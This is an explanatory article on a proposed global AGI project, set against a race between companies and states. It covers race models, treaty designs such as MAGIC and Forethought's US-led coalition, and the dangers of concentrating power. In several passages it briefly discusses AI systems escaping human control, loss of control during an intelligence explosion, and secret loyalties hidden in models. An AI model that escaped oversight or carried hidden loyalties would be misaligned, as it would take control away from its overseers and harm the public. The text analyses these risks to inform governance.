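# A global AGI project as an alternative to an AI race: whether it is feasible and whether it would be dictatorial

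## What a global AGI project would be

A global AGI project would be a joint effort by governments around the world, including those of the United States and China, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work that people can do. No such project exists. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), private companies do most of the development today, with minimal oversight. Advocates want to replace the competition among those companies, and among the states behind them, with one project that could slow down without being overtaken by a rival.

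*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares proposals for an international AI monopoly to the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans of 1946, in which American officials proposed an international authority over atomic energy. Much of the recent detailed work concerns something smaller than a worldwide project. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argues for a project by a group of democracies led by the United States. Both the worldwide and the smaller versions are joint projects, meaning AGI projects that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee.

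### The terms of the debate

Some definitions of AGI are more demanding than others. Forethought requires that the system also do the work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, and acknowledges that this is a much higher bar than some others use. Rendall and colleagues require only that it perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A system that could match the best lawyers and engineers at ten times their fees would be AGI by Rendall and colleagues' definition but not by Forethought's, so people who expect the same technical progress can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it already exists.

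Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Such a system would know more about viruses than the leading virologist and plan a military campaign better than the leading general.

The route from AGI to superintelligence that worries people most is an intelligence explosion, in which progress becomes very fast because AI does the research that improves AI. Each generation of systems would help to build a better one, which would then do the next round of research faster. Forethought imagines algorithms improving so much within a year that a developer could get the same result with a hundred-thousandth of the computation. Nobody knows whether this will happen. Sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues discuss point out that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything.

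Much of the concern about who builds AGI depends on whether the first project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the rest of the world. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a large enough intelligence explosion could provide one. The project might, for example, disarm every other military without bloodshed or sabotage all rival attempts at superintelligence, though Forethought calls these examples speculative. Their likelihood depends on how fast the explosion runs, how long it lasts and how little the project needs from outside suppliers. According to Rendall and colleagues, however, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

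The prospect of such a prize may be enough to cause a multipolar race, in which several companies or states compete to build AGI first and each is afraid to slow down alone. Companies are already racing. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others are competing to automate AI research itself. It is less clear whether states are racing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the American government fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Yet Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they note that Washington's repeated loosening of chip export controls does not look like consistent racing either. They do fear that talk of a race could cause one. If their assessment of the two countries is right,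 a global project founded now would restrain American companies at least as much as Beijing.

Control of a finished system depends largely on two things. The first is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts these open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, with Claude and GPT, which customers can reach only through an interface the developer controls. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it lost any practical way to recall them. A thief who copied secret weights would be in much the same position as someone who had downloaded public ones.

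The other is the model specification, the document that sets out how an AI should behave and whose instructions it should follow. Forethought suggests, for instance, that the specification of a jointly built AGI should rule out loyalty to any single country or person. The most obvious arrangement would give the project's governing board the last word wherever the specification is unclear or needs changing. Forethought observes that this would by default give the board ultimate control over the AGI and whatever the AGI went on to build.

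### Joint control and exclusivity

An international project can have joint control without exclusivity, or exclusivity without joint control, but people often conflate the two. Joint control means that several governments share the decisions about what to build, how it should behave and who may use it. Exclusivity means that nobody outside the project may develop AI beyond a set limit.

A project can have joint control without exclusivity. Forethought lists an "Airbus for AGI" among the threats that other democracies could make if the United States went ahead alone. The name refers to the aircraft maker that European governments set up to compete with American manufacturers. Several governments would own and steer the project, while American and Chinese developers would carry on as before. Its members would gain a say over one AGI, but the race would have another competitor.

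If one country won the race and then stopped the others, its project would be exclusive but not jointly controlled, since no other government would have any say. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended in 2024 that the United States compete fiercely for a lead and then use it to oversee an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that it is unclear how this would work, and that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States.

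Forethought treats monopoly and shared governance as separate aims. A monopoly, even a short one, would give the developer room to slow down during an intelligence explosion, when a pause of a few months could be very valuable. Shared governance would keep any single country from controlling superintelligence, which would lower the risk of a world dictatorship. On this view, most of the benefit comes from having both. Because the aims are separate, evidence that one is achievable is not evidence that the other is. For example, countries' willingness to share a laboratory would be little evidence that they could stop anyone else from opening one.

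Proposals also differ in how much AI development they would reserve for the project. Forethought's draft treaty sets a compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of calculations (FLOP) used to train a model. Member countries would need the project's permission to train anything above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and would have to accept checks that the resulting model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Most proposals go further and require all frontier development to happen inside the project, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). One note in that series argues instead that the project should limit only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and leave outsiders free to build systems for things like forecasting. The note leaves open whether this is technically possible. A narrow ban would provoke less resistance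 from industry, but enforcing it would require distinguishing harmless models from ones that could start an intelligence explosion.

### Five arrangements

Whether a global project is a good idea depends on what would happen without it. The table sets it beside four alternatives.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Competing private companies | The executives, boards and large shareholders of each company, within the law of its home country | The public, except as customers, workers and voters at home; nearly all foreign governments |
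| One dominant company | The chief executive, board and large shareholders of that company, for as long as its government lets them | Everyone above, and also the customers and staff who could once have gone to a rival |
| National project (controlled by one government) | The leaders of that government and the officials they appoint | All other states; possibly the country's own legislature and courts, if the work is secret |
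| Coalition project (some states only, usually the United States and its allies) | The member governments, according to their votes | Non-members, probably including China, and their citizens |
| Global project (including the United States and China, and open to all states) | All member governments, according to their votes | Formally, no state; in practice, people whose governments do not represent them, and perhaps small states |

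The table makes these arrangements look more settled than they are, and a company's position is the least secure. Forethought expects that either the chief executive or the company's governance structure would control a privately built AGI. In the second case, it thinks the executive might outwit the board, or start ignoring it once AGI existed. But the government, which has police and an army, can monitor the company and take it over. Forethought therefore thinks a private company is the least likely of the possible builders to end up ruling the world, and expects that the first private AGI project would probably turn into a hasty national one.

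Nobody is in that position over a national project. Hastings-Woodhouse analyses a case in which the United States government centralises AGI development under its direct control. Other countries could still threaten war, or refuse to supply the equipment that chip factories need, to get access to the model weights. A coalition would contain many of the countries able to make such threats. It would therefore add internal checks, because each member has reason to fear the others, but remove some external ones, because the members together are stronger and may own the whole semiconductor supply chain.

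The global project would include the most states and be the hardest to set up. Forethought considers a version led by the United Nations and says it would be more legitimate than a coalition and more likely to include China, whose absence could lead to racing or conflict. But Forethought also says this version would be less feasible, require larger concessions to authoritarian governments, and risk stalemate in the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

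### Where AI development stands in December 2026

Anthropic, an American company, has the strongest model that the public can use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, which an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar lag of a little over four months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Neither measure covers models that laboratories keep to themselves, so the true lead could be longer. On the public evidence, the leader is a few months ahead, which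 is not obviously enough time for anyone to dominate the world if progress continues at its ordinary pace.

AI progress may speed up because AI does a growing share of AI research, but the size of this effect is disputed. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October studying this at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses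 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. By contrast, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), on the model of that name, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, with some components automated and humans still involved.

Full automation, in which a system designs and builds its own successor without help, has not happened. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says so explicitly, but also reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code shipped is a poor measure of research progress, but it does show how the work has changed. Anthropic has told prospective shareholders that it may soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the earlier rate of progress because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research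 right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its study, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, which is very uncertain. But a three-month lead means more when the leader is speeding up and the followers are not, and the leader's acceleration also leaves less time to negotiate a treaty.

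### Feasibility and dictatorship

A global AGI project is feasible if governments would agree to found it and could then keep everyone else from building AGI. Whether it would be less dictatorial than control by one company, one government or one person is a separate question. Control is dictatorial if whoever holds it can impose decisions on people who cannot effectively contest them, refuse them or remove the decision-maker.

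The features that make a global AGI project feasible may also make it more dictatorial. The strongest state has to be willing to join, and the surest way to make it willing is to leave it with most of the power. Forethought would give the United States 52% of the votes and defends the figure on grounds of feasibility. The United States could then settle ordinary decisions alone, but would need the agreement of others for major ones. Exclusivity creates a similar difficulty, because the better a project is at stopping rivals, the fewer alternatives countries and citizens have if the project itself goes wrong.

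A fair design doesn't help if no government will join the project. Forethought worries that pressing hard for worldwide democratic control, which would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, could make any multilateral project less likely and leave the American government to build AGI alone. But a plan that no government would accept in December 2026 might become acceptable after a frightening accident or a sudden jump in capability, which is why Forethought wants to work out the details in advance.

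## What one project would change compared with several

A single AGI project could take precautions without fear of losing to a rival. But it would also lack competitors who could expose its mistakes, offer customers a better deal or hire staff who had lost faith in it. Whether one project would be better than several depends on how dangerous the race is and whether merging some of the competitors would end it.

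### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

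How much safety a team chooses depends on how much it would mind losing. The team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. If its enmity is 0, it is just as happy for the rival to win, and if its enmity is 1, it regards the rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up. The runner-up can still win if it sets its safety more than 0.2 below the leader's. Say that enmity is 1 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The runner-up will then drop to just under 0.3, because a nearly 30% chance of success is better than losing, which is worth nothing to it. The leader has to keep lowering its own safety until overtaking no longer pays. That point comes at 0.2, where the runner-up could win only by giving up precautions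 altogether. The general rule is:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

The same lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4 if enmity is 0.5, and full safety if enmity is 0.2 or less.

Merging teams changes the size of the lead. If three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 and the top two merge, the nearest rival is at least 0.6 behind instead of 0.2, and at enmity 1 the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to at least 0.6. A merger of the two trailing teams, however, might create a stronger runner-up and make the leader less careful. Sharing benefits reduces enmity. If the leader credibly promised the losers most of what its AI produced, they would have less reason to overtake it, and safety would rise without any merger. Armstrong and colleagues think joint projects could help in both ways, because working together may also build trust.

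Their formula for the overall risk gives an 83% chance of disaster with five teams and an enmity of 1, assuming capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Cutting the number of teams to two lowers the chance to 67%, as does keeping all five teams and halving their enmity. Doing both lowers it to 42%.

Surprisingly, the race in the model is safer when teams know less about capabilities. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows them all. AI developers can already learn a lot about where they stand from public leaderboards. If governments learned still more through inspections and the race continued anyway, the danger could increase.

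The model's scales are arbitrary and it leaves out a great deal, including regulators, wars and customers who prefer a safer product, so these percentages are not forecasts. It also assumes that the winner takes everything, that only the winner's precautions matter, that all teams dislike losing equally and that safety precautions always slow development. Some experimental evidence supports the model's idea that a trailing competitor will take risks to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. But people who run AI companies may behave differently from participants in a game.

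### Merging or slowing down together

Competitors might not need to merge if they could agree to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast companies would move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower lengthens the dangerous period but gives safety research time to accumulate. The paper takes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a race between three companies has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and calculates how other arrangements would change that risk.

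| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| A common speed rule that may add at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies with no prize for finishing early | 55 months | 12% |
| A common speed rule with no limit on the delay | 69 months | 6% |

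If the number of companies in Gan's formula is set to one, that company chooses the same speed as companies under the unlimited common rule. So in this model a merger achieves the lowest risk, but so does the common rule, provided it binds every company. If just one of the three companies slows to the agreed speed, the others slow down only a little, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

A racing company will accept another month's delay only if that month removes 33 times as much danger as companies under a common rule would require. About 94% of the difference comes from the contest for the prize, and the rest comes from each company ignoring the danger that its speed creates for the others. Armstrong and colleagues found something similar about enmity: competitors who will share the prize anyway have much less reason to hurry.

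The figures depend heavily on the assumed starting risk. If the three racing companies have a 25% chance of catastrophe rather than 75%, the unlimited common rule lowers it to about 4%, and removing the prize accounts for a smaller share of the reduction. If safety research taught nobody anything, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even companies under a common rule would go at full speed. The row with a one-year limit may be the most relevant to a real project. A joint project that could hold back for only a year would lower the risk from 75% to 47%, well short of what a longer delay could achieve.

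A voluntary slowdown has some support in the industry. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower capability development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a game in which two firms choose their speed at every moment. When the danger is low, no equilibrium keeps two evenly matched firms going slowly permanently. The same would presumably be true if executives believed the danger was small, whatever the true risk. Any agreement to slow down would then have to come from someone with the power to enforce it.

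### What states risk by racing

A race between governments has dangers that these models of competing developers leave out. Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to superintelligence may lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of what it builds.

The danger of losing is simple. At most one country can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States.

A race could lead to war in several ways. It would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might automate its launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win. And a government that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues have doubts about this last possibility,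 because they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless and that many politicians would dismiss as science fiction. But they think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

They think loss of control could be far worse than either. Building AGI is faster and easier for developers who ignore safety, so the least cautious developer may finish first. A race would also leave less time for research on making AI do what its designers intend, and it would encourage secrecy, which makes public debate and joint research harder.

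They discuss an international monopoly as one remedy, but they think joint safety research might succeed even if a monopoly proved impossible. No country gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, for much the same reason. Sharing safety research wouldn't stop the race, but it would make the winner more likely to know how to control its AI.

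*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the assumptions behind a race to argue against it, in answer to supporters of racing who accept all this but still say that their country has no choice. A race to superintelligence makes sense only if the first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, and if governments understand this. But an American project would then threaten China's survival, giving China good reason to steal the research or attack the data centres. The United States cannot keep its lead if theft is easy, and China has more reason to attack if theft is impossible.

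If the same assumption holds, winning the race would also be dangerous. Losing control of an AI able to overpower the Chinese armed forces would be catastrophic, and an AI could give such an advantage only if its abilities had grown extremely fast, which is when keeping control is hardest. Even an AI that stayed under control would give a few people in a company or a security agency the same advantage over the rest of the United States, and the country might lose the democracy it was trying to protect.

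Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks the other has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each government enough confidence to hold back.

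The argument's weak point is the payoff of 2 for racing alone. A government confident of winning and of controlling the result might put that payoff above 10, and it would then be in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. They expect that government to go ahead if it cares above all about its own survival. Their argument therefore works only if leaders fear superintelligence enough. It would also justify a verified agreement not to build superintelligence at least as well as a joint project to build it.

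### One Western project or several

A merger within one country is much easier to arrange than one between rival countries. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers what would change if the West, which they largely equate with the United States, developed AGI in one project instead of several.

A single project would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams within one project can also compete, and the government could restrain separate companies through regulation. The relevant comparison is therefore with well-regulated companies, not unregulated ones.

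The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Putting all Western chips in one project could speed up development and lengthen the American lead. The United States would then have more time to slow down later, when the work became most dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and might be better at merging them. A single project could also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and it might provoke China to interfere, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause, however large its lead.

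Centralising would also have mixed effects on security. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could draw on the government's best security. But it would be a more attractive target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. A big enough project would also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. Hadshar and Davidson expect one project to protect its model weights better than several would, but they also expect China to try harder to steal them. Centralising would therefore improve protection against terrorists and minor states more than protection against China.

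They worry most about concentration of power. Without competing Western projects, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would be easier to hide a secret loyalty in an AI, meaning a bias towards the interests of its developers or some small group. Customers would lose out too, because competition pushes companies to sell their best systems early and cheaply, and people without access to very powerful AI could be at the mercy of those who have it. Finally, the project and the government would grow closer, because the president can give more attention to one project than to five.

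Good design could reduce some of these dangers. The project might let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law might bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last. A monopoly could stop selling its best model by changing its policy, since it has no rivals to lose customers to.

They tentatively conclude that centralising would probably do more harm than good, although they stress that they could easily be wrong. They think the race with China would probably intensify, regulation could control much of the racing among Western companies, and the government could keep several projects secure. If so, the benefits of centralising would be too small to make up for the concentration of power. They also put the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many other researchers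 do. Someone who puts it at 50% would care more about slowing down and might reasonably conclude the opposite.

The assumption about regulation looks weaker than it did in 2024. On September 29, 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits. As Gan points out, the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Gan calculates that if audits led all three companies to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe might fall only from 75% to 54%, because the companies would use part of the extra safety to race faster. With the same spending and a common speed rule, it might fall to 4%. Governments could still regulate speed, but so far the accord gives little reason to expect that they will.

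Hadshar and Davidson dispute the view that comparing one project with several is pointless because AGI development will end up in one project anyway. Rising costs may reduce the number of developers, but a second project can still cover its costs if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it. A government can influence companies through contracts without merging them. It could also stop the leading developer from getting too far ahead by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

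They conclude that how a project is run matters more than how many there are. For instance, a single project might only train and test models, leaving private companies to adapt and sell them. If there were several projects, each might need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. These two arrangements are fairly similar, and either seems much better than an unsupervised monopoly or an unregulated race.

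### From companies to blocs

If the United States and its allies merged their AGI projects, their companies would no longer race one another, but the coalition as a whole might race with China and any countries that joined China.

Armstrong and colleagues' formula shows how this could make matters worse. Suppose only American companies are racing, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity between them is 0.4. The leader's safety level is then 0.5. Now suppose the companies merge, and China responds by starting its own project. If the coalition is 0.4 ahead, twice the old lead, but enmity between the blocs is 1, its safety level falls to 0.4. The merger improves safety only if it increases the lead by a larger factor than it increases enmity.

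Whether China is already racing therefore matters a great deal. If it is, the coalition faces a hostile competitor with or without a merger, and a longer lead would help. If it is not, a coalition formed to win a race could start one. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing. Two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

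A coalition could try to keep enmity down. Forethought's work on AGI and world government recommends giving non-participating countries major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty, and making the project's governing arrangements explicitly temporary. In the formula, a believable promise that halved China's enmity would improve safety as much as doubling the coalition's lead. But China would have to believe the promise, and it would have little reason to trust a project that may soon be strong enough to break all its promises.

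### The case against a single dominant project

Even if a merger ended the race, it would leave one organisation with enormous power. In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) compares such a project to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which would let its owner dominate the world and corrupts even people who want to use it well. The essay is deliberately one-sided, and Cotton-Barratt accepts that a single project might be the best option available and that having many developers could make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

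Part of the objection is about legitimacy. A project that gathers enough power to take over the world disempowers everybody else, whatever its intentions. Even if it treats them well, it could stop whenever it chose. Cotton-Barratt contrasts this with a business that grows rich by selling people things they want, since its customers can refuse to buy. A large international coalition would be more legitimate than one company or country, but not fully legitimate without its citizens' support, and a fast intelligence explosion might leave no time to ask for it.

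The other part is about how power affects the people who have it. On this account, most people and organisations behave decently partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. A project that no longer needed anyone's approval would escape that pressure. Its leaders would hear less criticism, because subordinates hide bad news from powerful people. The job would also attract people who wanted power for its own sake. Governments are subject to the same effects, so putting several of them in charge would not automatically solve the problem.

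Cotton-Barratt thinks even three projects would be considerably better than one. They would have to compete for customers, and if one behaved badly the others could punish it, though they might also collude. A single project could license its models to many companies, which would spread some of the benefits, but whoever granted the licences could withdraw them.

Competition can also make developers safer. Hadshar and Davidson describe a race to the top, in which companies look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can recognise them. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out this effect because nobody in it rewards safety. There is some evidence for the effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety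 measures, but there is limited evidence that the measures work in the long term, and companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first.

Races to the top probably work best at reducing faults that customers notice, such as a model giving dangerous advice or deleting their files. Customers cannot easily tell whether a model would try to escape human control once it became much more capable. And if such an escape harmed the whole world, a careful company's customers would suffer as much as a careless one's. So competition is a better safeguard against shoddy products and abuses of power than against the catastrophes that people most want a monopoly to prevent.

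### From a Western project to a global one

Much of the case against a single Western project depends on how China would react, and that part does not apply to a global project. If China were a genuine member, it would have less reason to start a rival project or blockade Taiwan, and Hadshar and Davidson's main reason for expecting more racing would disappear.

Limiting the speed of separate projects, the alternative to merging them, also works less well between countries than within one. The US government can regulate American companies, but no government has authority over both the United States and China. The two countries could agree on a common limit on the speed of development and keep their projects separate, which in Gan's model would do as much good as a merger, but each would have to trust the other to keep to the limit in laboratories it did not run.

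Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* favors a monopoly because it would let the developer slow down, prioritize uses of AI with less economic or military value, and ban especially dangerous uses. A global project could do these things at least as well as a Western one, as long as nobody outside it was close to building AGI.

The problem of concentrated power also applies to a global project, and it is worse in one respect because no comparable power would remain outside the project. A Western monopoly would still face an independent China, which could be an alternative supplier for other countries and might be able to resist. However, a global project would be less closely tied to any one president, as long as the United States did not dominate it.

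In a single project, China would have less need to steal weights that it partly owned, although criminals and non-member states would want them as much as ever. The bigger security worry would be theft by members. Engineers from every large member state would need some access to the work, and any of those states could take a copy and continue in secret. An outside thief might need time to understand what it had stolen, but a member would already employ people who had helped to build it. The race would then restart with the competitors almost level, which by Armstrong and colleagues' formula means almost no safety.

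## The designs that have been proposed

A joint project would not by itself stop outsiders from building AGI, and the published designs differ widely in how they would deal with this. Two would outlaw the most advanced AI development everywhere else. Others would put pressure on outsiders by controlling chips or trade, and several would just add another laboratory to the existing ones.

### One laboratory and a worldwide ban

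Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The United States and China might found it with a group of supporters, but they would have to promise early on that every other country could join. Its scientists would work in one highly secure facility in a neutral country such as Singapore, or perhaps in a network of fewer than ten laboratories.

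Members would outlaw training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP everywhere else and order cloud-computing companies to block them. They would also check one another's compliance, track advanced chips, and refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or cheated. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud.

Hausenloy and colleagues want a monopoly because they think testing a finished system comes too late. An AI might improve dangerously fast during training, so supervisors would have to watch the training and be able to abort it. A monopoly would also free researchers from commercial pressure to choose powerful designs over safe ones. The researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs whose limits they could predict. They would move on to something more powerful only after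 proving those designs safe, and would stop and wait if they had no proof.

The limit now looks very low. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that GPT-4 took 20 times as much computation as MAGIC would allow outsiders, and Llama 3 40 times. Meta has published the weights of Llama 3, so no ban on training could take that model out of circulation. A government that adopted the plan today would have to raise the limit or outlaw the training of models weaker than those people already use. Better algorithms need less computation to reach the same ability, so the limit would have to fall over time.

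*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a later version of the plan, nevertheless keeps the threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It adds an emergency mechanism for halting development and a second, lower threshold. Companies would have to show that a system above the lower threshold was safe before they built it.

All members would share the benefits of MAGIC's work. These would come first from narrow AI for scientific problems, such as finding new medicines, because the results cost almost nothing to share. General-purpose systems would come later, if the scientists judged them safe enough. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that letting every country into the laboratory would make secrets harder to protect, so they suggest that many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most sensitive research. Many countries would therefore give up advanced AI in return for benefits from a laboratory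 that their own scientists might never enter. Hausenloy and colleagues expect them to accept this for safety and economic gains, but do not examine whether the ban is politically feasible. They imagine it starting with national bans in the United States and a few other countries.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a treaty with a less sweeping ban. The paper, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, divides AI into four levels of risk. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and developers of higher-risk AI would need licences based on common standards. Only an international joint laboratory could develop or run very high-risk AI. Nobody, including the laboratory, could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures existed.

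The CIGI plan also separates research from enforcement. A council would make the main political decisions, a scientific commission would advise it, an agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and another body would settle disputes. The laboratory would only do research, whereas in Miotti's version of MAGIC the institution that develops advanced AI also enforces the limits on everyone else. CIGI's arrangement seems safer, since a laboratory that polices its competitors has an interest in keeping them small and judging its own work leniently.

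A core group of countries could start the CIGI system, but it would eventually have to cover every country. Cass-Beggs and colleagues support it mainly because governments cannot protect their citizens from dangerous AI built abroad, and because a few people in a handful of companies are now making choices that affect everyone. Other agreements under the same treaty would spread the benefits through income transfers or subsidised goods. They want governments to make this promise early, because countries are more likely to agree to share wealth that no one has made yet. *A Joint International AI Lab*, a later CIGI paper by Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), draws lessons on how to run and govern the facility from Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens.

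### Coalitions led by the United States

Forethought's plan would include fewer countries and favour the United States much more. William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote it, calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. It would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose companies are essential to making chips.

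Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join. Like any other country, China could become an ordinary member by buying shares and accepting the rules. Companies could buy non-voting shares.

The project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the research. It might fund training runs three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would probably bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts because it would give the project a long enough lead to stop and start. But the chance to gain such a lead may not last. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments might find it politically difficult to spend that much, let alone ten times as much, on a single project.

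Member countries would contribute money, goods or services, and would need permission for any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. In return, they would get profits in proportion to their investment, a say in decisions and the right to buy the most advanced chips.

Countries that did not join could still be "in good standing" if they trained no large models without permission and did not attack members. They could then buy access to some of the project's models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Any country that broke the conditions for good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

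Countries in good standing would also share 10% of the equity, half divided equally and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, a country with 1% of their combined population would receive about 0.08% of the profits. That could be an enormous sum if AGI were as profitable as its developers hope, but it would give the country very little influence.

Forethought argues that an international project could bring most of its benefits even if countries other than the United States had meaningful influence over only a few major decisions. Limiting their influence would also reduce bureaucracy. The founding treaty would be temporary, and members would have to agree on a permanent arrangement within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. If an intelligence explosion happened before that deadline, the United States might become so much stronger than its partners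 that they would have little to bargain with.

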